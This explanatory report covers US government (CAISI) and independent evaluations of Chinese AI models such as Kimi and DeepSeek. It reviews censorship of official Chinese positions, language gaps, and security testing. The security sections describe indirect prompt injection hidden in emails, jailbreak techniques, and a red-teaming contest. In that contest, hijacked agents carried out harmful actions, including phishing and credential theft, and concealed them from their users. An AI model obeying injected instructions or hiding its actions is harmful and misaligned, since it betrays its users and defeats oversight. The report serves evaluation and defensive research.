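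*InfoOps Bench* (2026) used a similar control with 50 factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving the critical ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving the critical claims (83%) than with those involving harmless ones (70%). NIST mentions no comparable control for Kimi, although its chart includes GPT-5, which partly makes up for this.

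Kimi's higher score in Chinese has at least two plausible explanations. Moonshot may have trained the model to follow official positions mainly when users write in Chinese, or the model may have learned them from censored Chinese text. Pan and Xu, who didn't test Kimi, tried to separate these explanations by asking other models the same questions in both languages. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but language made less difference than whether a model came from China. The gap between models from China and other models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu concluded that training data alone couldn't explain the censorship, but cautioned that an observational study can't prove that regulation caused it.

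### Other tests of Kimi

Researchers outside the US government have also tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations, funded *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report on Chinese models abroad. For the report, Colville, Yang and colleagues put the same questions to the downloadable model, hosted on Hugging Face without internet access, and to the chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web.

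The downloadable version kept close to official Chinese positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy, religious freedom and China's foreign policy. The chatbot gave balanced answers on some of these subjects, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began answering from international sources, then stopped and showed a refusal message. CAISI linked these interruptions to a filter that Moonshot had registered with China's internet regulator in March 2024.

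CAISI may have run Kimi's weights itself, as it had done with DeepSeek's. If so, Kimi's 26% score describes the version that developers download, and people who use Moonshot's website may see fewer talking points and more interrupted answers. Where a model is hosted can change its answers a good deal. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China, while a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not.

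The Swedish-funded report is harder to reconcile with NIST's description of Kimi as "relatively uncensored" in English. The questions the report quotes are in English, and one answer about organising protests across borders assumed a Chinese setting although the question named no country. The two findings can both be true, because a 7% average can include a few subjects on which the model repeats the official line at length. Colville and colleagues picked subjects where they expected this to happen and repeated a question three times when they doubted the first answer. Their study shows the kind of answers the model can give but doesn't provide a rate to compare with CAISI's.

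They also distinguished hard propaganda, which recites slogans, from soft propaganda, which steers the reader by choosing what to include. When they asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, Kimi's chatbot put a "South Xinjiang Study Tour" first in six separate attempts. It never mentioned the involvement of Beijing Normal University, one of the two universities behind the tour. They found that Beijing Normal had worked with Xinjiang government bodies on international communication. A checklist of talking points would probably miss a recommendation like this, since it makes no political claim.

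In April 2026, CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, tested a later Kimi model, K2.5. It asked K2.5 and three other Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how much material about China had displaced material about the country in question. On the ten most sensitive topics, 41% of K2.5's English answers and 83% of its Mandarin answers scored 2 or 3. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

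These percentages are much higher than CAISI's, but they measure something different, the share of a newer model's answers that drift substantially towards China on the ten worst topics. Both studies found a large gap between languages. Not all Chinese models show this gap, since Qwen 3.5's failure rate was about 14% in both languages. On some subjects, asking in English doesn't help much either. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave DeepSeek R1 0 out of 10 on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in both languages.

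CEIAS asked each question only once and relied on an AI grader. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosting companies may add their own instructions. Its results therefore reflect what an OpenRouter user would typically have seen, and the downloaded weights may behave differently.

NIST doesn't specify whether CAISI's Chinese questions used Simplified characters, as in mainland China, or Traditional characters, as in Taiwan, so it's unclear whether Kimi's 26% would hold for a reader in Taipei. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, treated the two scripts as separate conditions, asking 1,200 questions in Simplified characters, Traditional characters and English.

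### Models built on Chinese models

Companies often build products on open-weight models, so it matters whether censorship carries over. That seems to depend on how they build them. Colville and colleagues tested models that developers had made by further training Chinese models, and found that much of the Chinese government's line survived. The Japanese company Abeja had built its model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials, and in one reply it wrote that it was inclined to support Beijing's official position. Retraining a large model thoroughly is expensive, which gives developers a reason to leave such answers unchanged.

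The American company CTGT got a different result in July 2026 with distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Semafor reported that CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each made up of a question about China and a similar control question. Four AI models from different companies judged the answers. The teacher refused to discuss sensitive subjects or whitewashed them, but the student did neither.

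CTGT distilled DeepSeek into OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as described in its post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, and the resulting model kept the behaviour of its American base. This showed that an American model needn't pick up censorship from a Chinese model it learns from. Semafor's headline, which said censorship in Chinese models "can be undone", goes further than the experiment, because CTGT didn't remove censorship from a Chinese model.

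Both results come from Qwen and DeepSeek models, so they are only indirect evidence about Kimi. The Abeja case is the closer parallel for products built directly on Kimi's weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2. A company building such a product would need to test its finished model in every language its customers use, since it couldn't infer how closely that model still followed CCP narratives from CAISI's score for the original or CTGT's result for a distilled model.

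## Did CAISI test the model's security, and what have critics said?

CAISI published no security results for Kimi K2 Thinking. It measured how well the model could hack, but NIST reported nothing on how easily an attacker could make the model act against its user, or how readily it would help with harmful requests. NIST doesn't say whether CAISI skipped those tests or ran them and withheld the results.

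### Hacking skill and resistance to attack

A cyber benchmark such as Cybench measures how often a model succeeds in breaking into something when told to. To test for agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, the evaluator gives the model a harmless job, such as summarising a user's emails, hides an attacker's instructions in one of the emails, and checks whether the model follows those instructions. A jailbreak test measures safeguards, the training or filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The evaluator words such requests to get round the safeguards and counts how often the model complies.

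A model can be excellent at breaking into servers and still obey a forged instruction in an email. Hacking takes technical knowledge, whereas resisting the instruction depends on whether training has taught the model to distinguish its user's wishes from other text it reads. A hijacked agent that can hack may also do more damage than one that can't. Kimi's CVE-Bench score gives some idea of how useful the model would be to an attacker, but doesn't show how safe it would be to let it read a user's email.

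CAISI knew how to run hijacking tests before it evaluated Kimi. NIST has described experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a free set of tests from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging.

### The DeepSeek results

In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models for hijacking and jailbreaks. NIST announced that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

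The hijacking figure is harder to interpret because the announcement gives only a ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% versus 1% or 60% versus 5%, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their accounts.

Neither DeepSeek result can be assumed to apply to Kimi, because Moonshot trained its model separately and resistance to these attacks depends heavily on training. Resistance can change sharply even between models from the same company. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, showed this with results from a public benchmark of harmful biology questions. Tencent's Hunyuan models went from refusing 98% of the questions to refusing 6% in later releases, and ByteDance's Doubao models went from 96% to 7%.

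### Independent tests of Kimi K2 Thinking

The best evidence on hijacking comes from a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including Kimi K2 Thinking. The models worked as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave its user an answer that concealed it.

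Attackers hijacked Kimi in 4.8% of attempts. The rates for the other models ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best American model, to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst. Kimi can't process images, so it skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst. This slightly favors Kimi in the comparison with Gemini, but Gemini would still have come last without those scenarios.

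Dziemian and colleagues then reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model. About 30% worked on Kimi K2 Thinking, compared with 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The version of Kimi that doesn't reason before answering did somewhat worse, at 35%. The Chinese model was far from the safest in the contest, but it resisted these attacks better than some American models did.

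Ordinary users should not expect the 4.8% rate. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any extra filters around their models. But an agent may read thousands of emails and web pages a day, so even a low rate could matter. The figure can't be compared with CAISI's twelvefold ratio for DeepSeek, because the contest used different attacks and counted participants' failed drafts as attempts.

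The contest also provides some evidence that capability scores can't replace a security test. Across the models, the correlation between GPQA scores and the rate of successful attacks was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Kimi and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Three CAISI staff helped write the paper. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argued that comparing models' security can help users understand the risks of adopting them, which is a good argument for including such a comparison in the Kimi evaluation.

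The evidence on harmful requests is thinner. Remler reported that Kimi K2 Thinking refused a high share of the biology questions on the benchmark that had exposed Tencent and ByteDance. But he suspected that Chinese developers add safety measures to match published scores, because refusal rates recovered only after the collapse became public. A model that refuses plainly worded questions may still give in to a jailbreak. Remler also found that Moonshot's own documents gave at best a cursory account of security.

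### CAISI's later tests of Chinese models

CAISI resumed security testing in 2026, but not for every model. The table shows which kinds of results it published in four of its evaluations.

| Models | Published | Hacking skill | Agent hijacking | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No |
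| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Only during hacking tests |

For GLM-5.2, CAISI built a simulated workspace with emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, chose the most effective ones for each model on a separate set of scenarios, and counted how often those succeeded. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American models.

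CAISI's security and safeguards tests included Kimi K2.6, a successor to K2 Thinking, as a comparison model. CAISI published K2.6's scores only in charts, but judged GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 overtly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

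CAISI warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a jailbreak score for such a model mainly measures how easily people could misuse it through prompts alone. In a hijacking, however, the victim is the person running the agent, who has good reason to keep its defences in place. The missing hijacking test is therefore probably the more serious omission for a company considering building agents on Kimi K2 Thinking.

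CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. NIST reported on 23 July 2026 that both offices found K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

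The evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the American models have, in order to measure those models' full ability, so the assessment doesn't show that K3 was more willing to attack than American models are in ordinary use. It also doesn't show how K2 Thinking would have behaved, since K3 is a later and much larger model.

### Reactions to the Kimi evaluation

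Moonshot appears not to have responded publicly to the Kimi evaluation, and there are few signs that journalists or researchers examined the results when they came out. The most substantial discussion came six months later, in Remler's report for CNAS.

Remler called the DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations the strongest evidence that Chinese models have CCP ideology built into them. He also wrote that the models become more aligned with that ideology "with each newer, better model", but the scores don't support this. In Chinese, DeepSeek's score rose from 9.3% for R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528, but the newer, more capable V3.1 scored only 12%. Kimi's score can't be compared with these earlier ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, tested alongside Kimi, scored about 14%.

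Remler explained what the cyber scores mean in practice, which CAISI's evaluation did not do. He judged from Cybench results that Kimi K2 Thinking could handle common, straightforward security testing but needed human guidance for complex, multi-step exploits. He thinks governments should pay more attention to such thresholds and less to how far China trails the United States, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American model could do it better.

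The two approaches lead to different conclusions about Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented K3's low scores as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. Under Remler's approach, the one network attack K3 completed would matter more than its gap with US rivals. CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking consists almost entirely of comparisons with rival models, so it is better suited to Shen's approach.

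### The dispute over the DeepSeek report

The DeepSeek report drew much more public comment. Lutnick called it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". Axios quoted Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said Chinese models were easier to subvert and spreading fast, "like Huawei on steroids".

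The most detailed attack on the report came from Hartford (2025), a developer of open-weight models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science", meant to protect American companies from free competition. He disclosed that he makes uncensored models, which gives him a stake in how people see weak safeguards.

Hartford stressed that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. He invited readers to run the models on their own computers and confirm that no data left the machine. This is a fair response to people who thought the weights would secretly send their data to China, but it doesn't address CAISI's finding about hijacking. A hijacked agent sends data out through the tools its user has given it, such as an email account, wherever the model is running.

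He also accused NIST of deliberately blurring the difference between DeepSeek's own online service, which sends users' data to China, and weights that people run themselves. The tests don't support this accusation, since TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran the weights locally. The complaint fits Lutnick's statement better, because he warned against relying on foreign AI in general without making that distinction.

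Hartford's argument about CAISI's choice of comparison models is stronger. He said that open models generally have fewer safety layers than closed ones, and that CAISI had made this look like a Chinese problem by leaving out models such as Mistral and Meta's Llama. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, which Hartford called "hilariously easy to jailbreak" without giving any measurements. NIST's announcement doesn't break down the 8% figure by model, so readers can't tell how gpt-oss did. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model tested later, withstood every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, which counts against blaming either Chinese origin or open weights alone.

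### Which criticisms apply to Kimi?

NIST wrote about Kimi much more neutrally than it did about DeepSeek. The headline on the DeepSeek announcement included the phrase "Shortcomings and Risks", while the Kimi page has a neutral title and begins by calling the model the most capable from a PRC developer. The Kimi page doesn't contain the words "adversary", "risk" or "national security", and NIST gives no advice there on whether to use the model. Hartford's charge of scaremongering would be hard to apply to this page. The restraint may partly be a result of the narrower tests, since the most alarming passages about DeepSeek concerned hijacking and jailbreaks.

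His complaint about missing open models only partly applies to the Kimi evaluation, because CAISI compared Kimi with gpt-oss and three DeepSeek models. His objection to private tests does apply, because CAISI did not publish its questions about China or the full set of its CVE-Bench tasks.

His point that CAISI looks for Chinese bias but never for American bias also holds. CAISI did not test whether any model repeats the US government's official line. The White House had asked only for the Chinese test, which explains the choice, but the comparison is still uneven.

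### The case for more testing

CNAS criticises CAISI for testing too few Chinese models and publishing too slowly. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, and the Energy Department to run a classified programme of adversarial tests. He accepts that running a model locally keeps data out of China, but argues that it doesn't remove the vulnerabilities in the model's weights. He adds that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

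Remler, who used to lead AI policy at the State Department, developed the argument in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). He wrote that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He recalled that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. He estimated that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation.

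Remler wants testing to lead to standards and then to restrictions, and he wants the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers. He overstated the evidence when he wrote in Just Security that CAISI's five reports on Chinese models had found significant security vulnerabilities, since the evaluation of K2 Thinking contained no security test. He also predicted that no Chinese model would come close to meeting standards for resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, only weeks after CAISI had published partly favourable results for GLM-5.2.

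His complaint about speed does apply to Kimi K2 Thinking, because CAISI published its results 36 days after the model came out. CAISI and UK AISI took only a week for Kimi K3, but they published results from just one exploit benchmark and one simulated network. A 72-hour limit would probably make evaluations even narrower, and the main weakness of the K2 Thinking evaluation was that it left out security.

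Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argued for testing all models before and after release for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could then allow only models that pass into the American market. Giving Chinese and American developers the same tests would remove one of Hartford's grounds for calling the evaluations protectionist.
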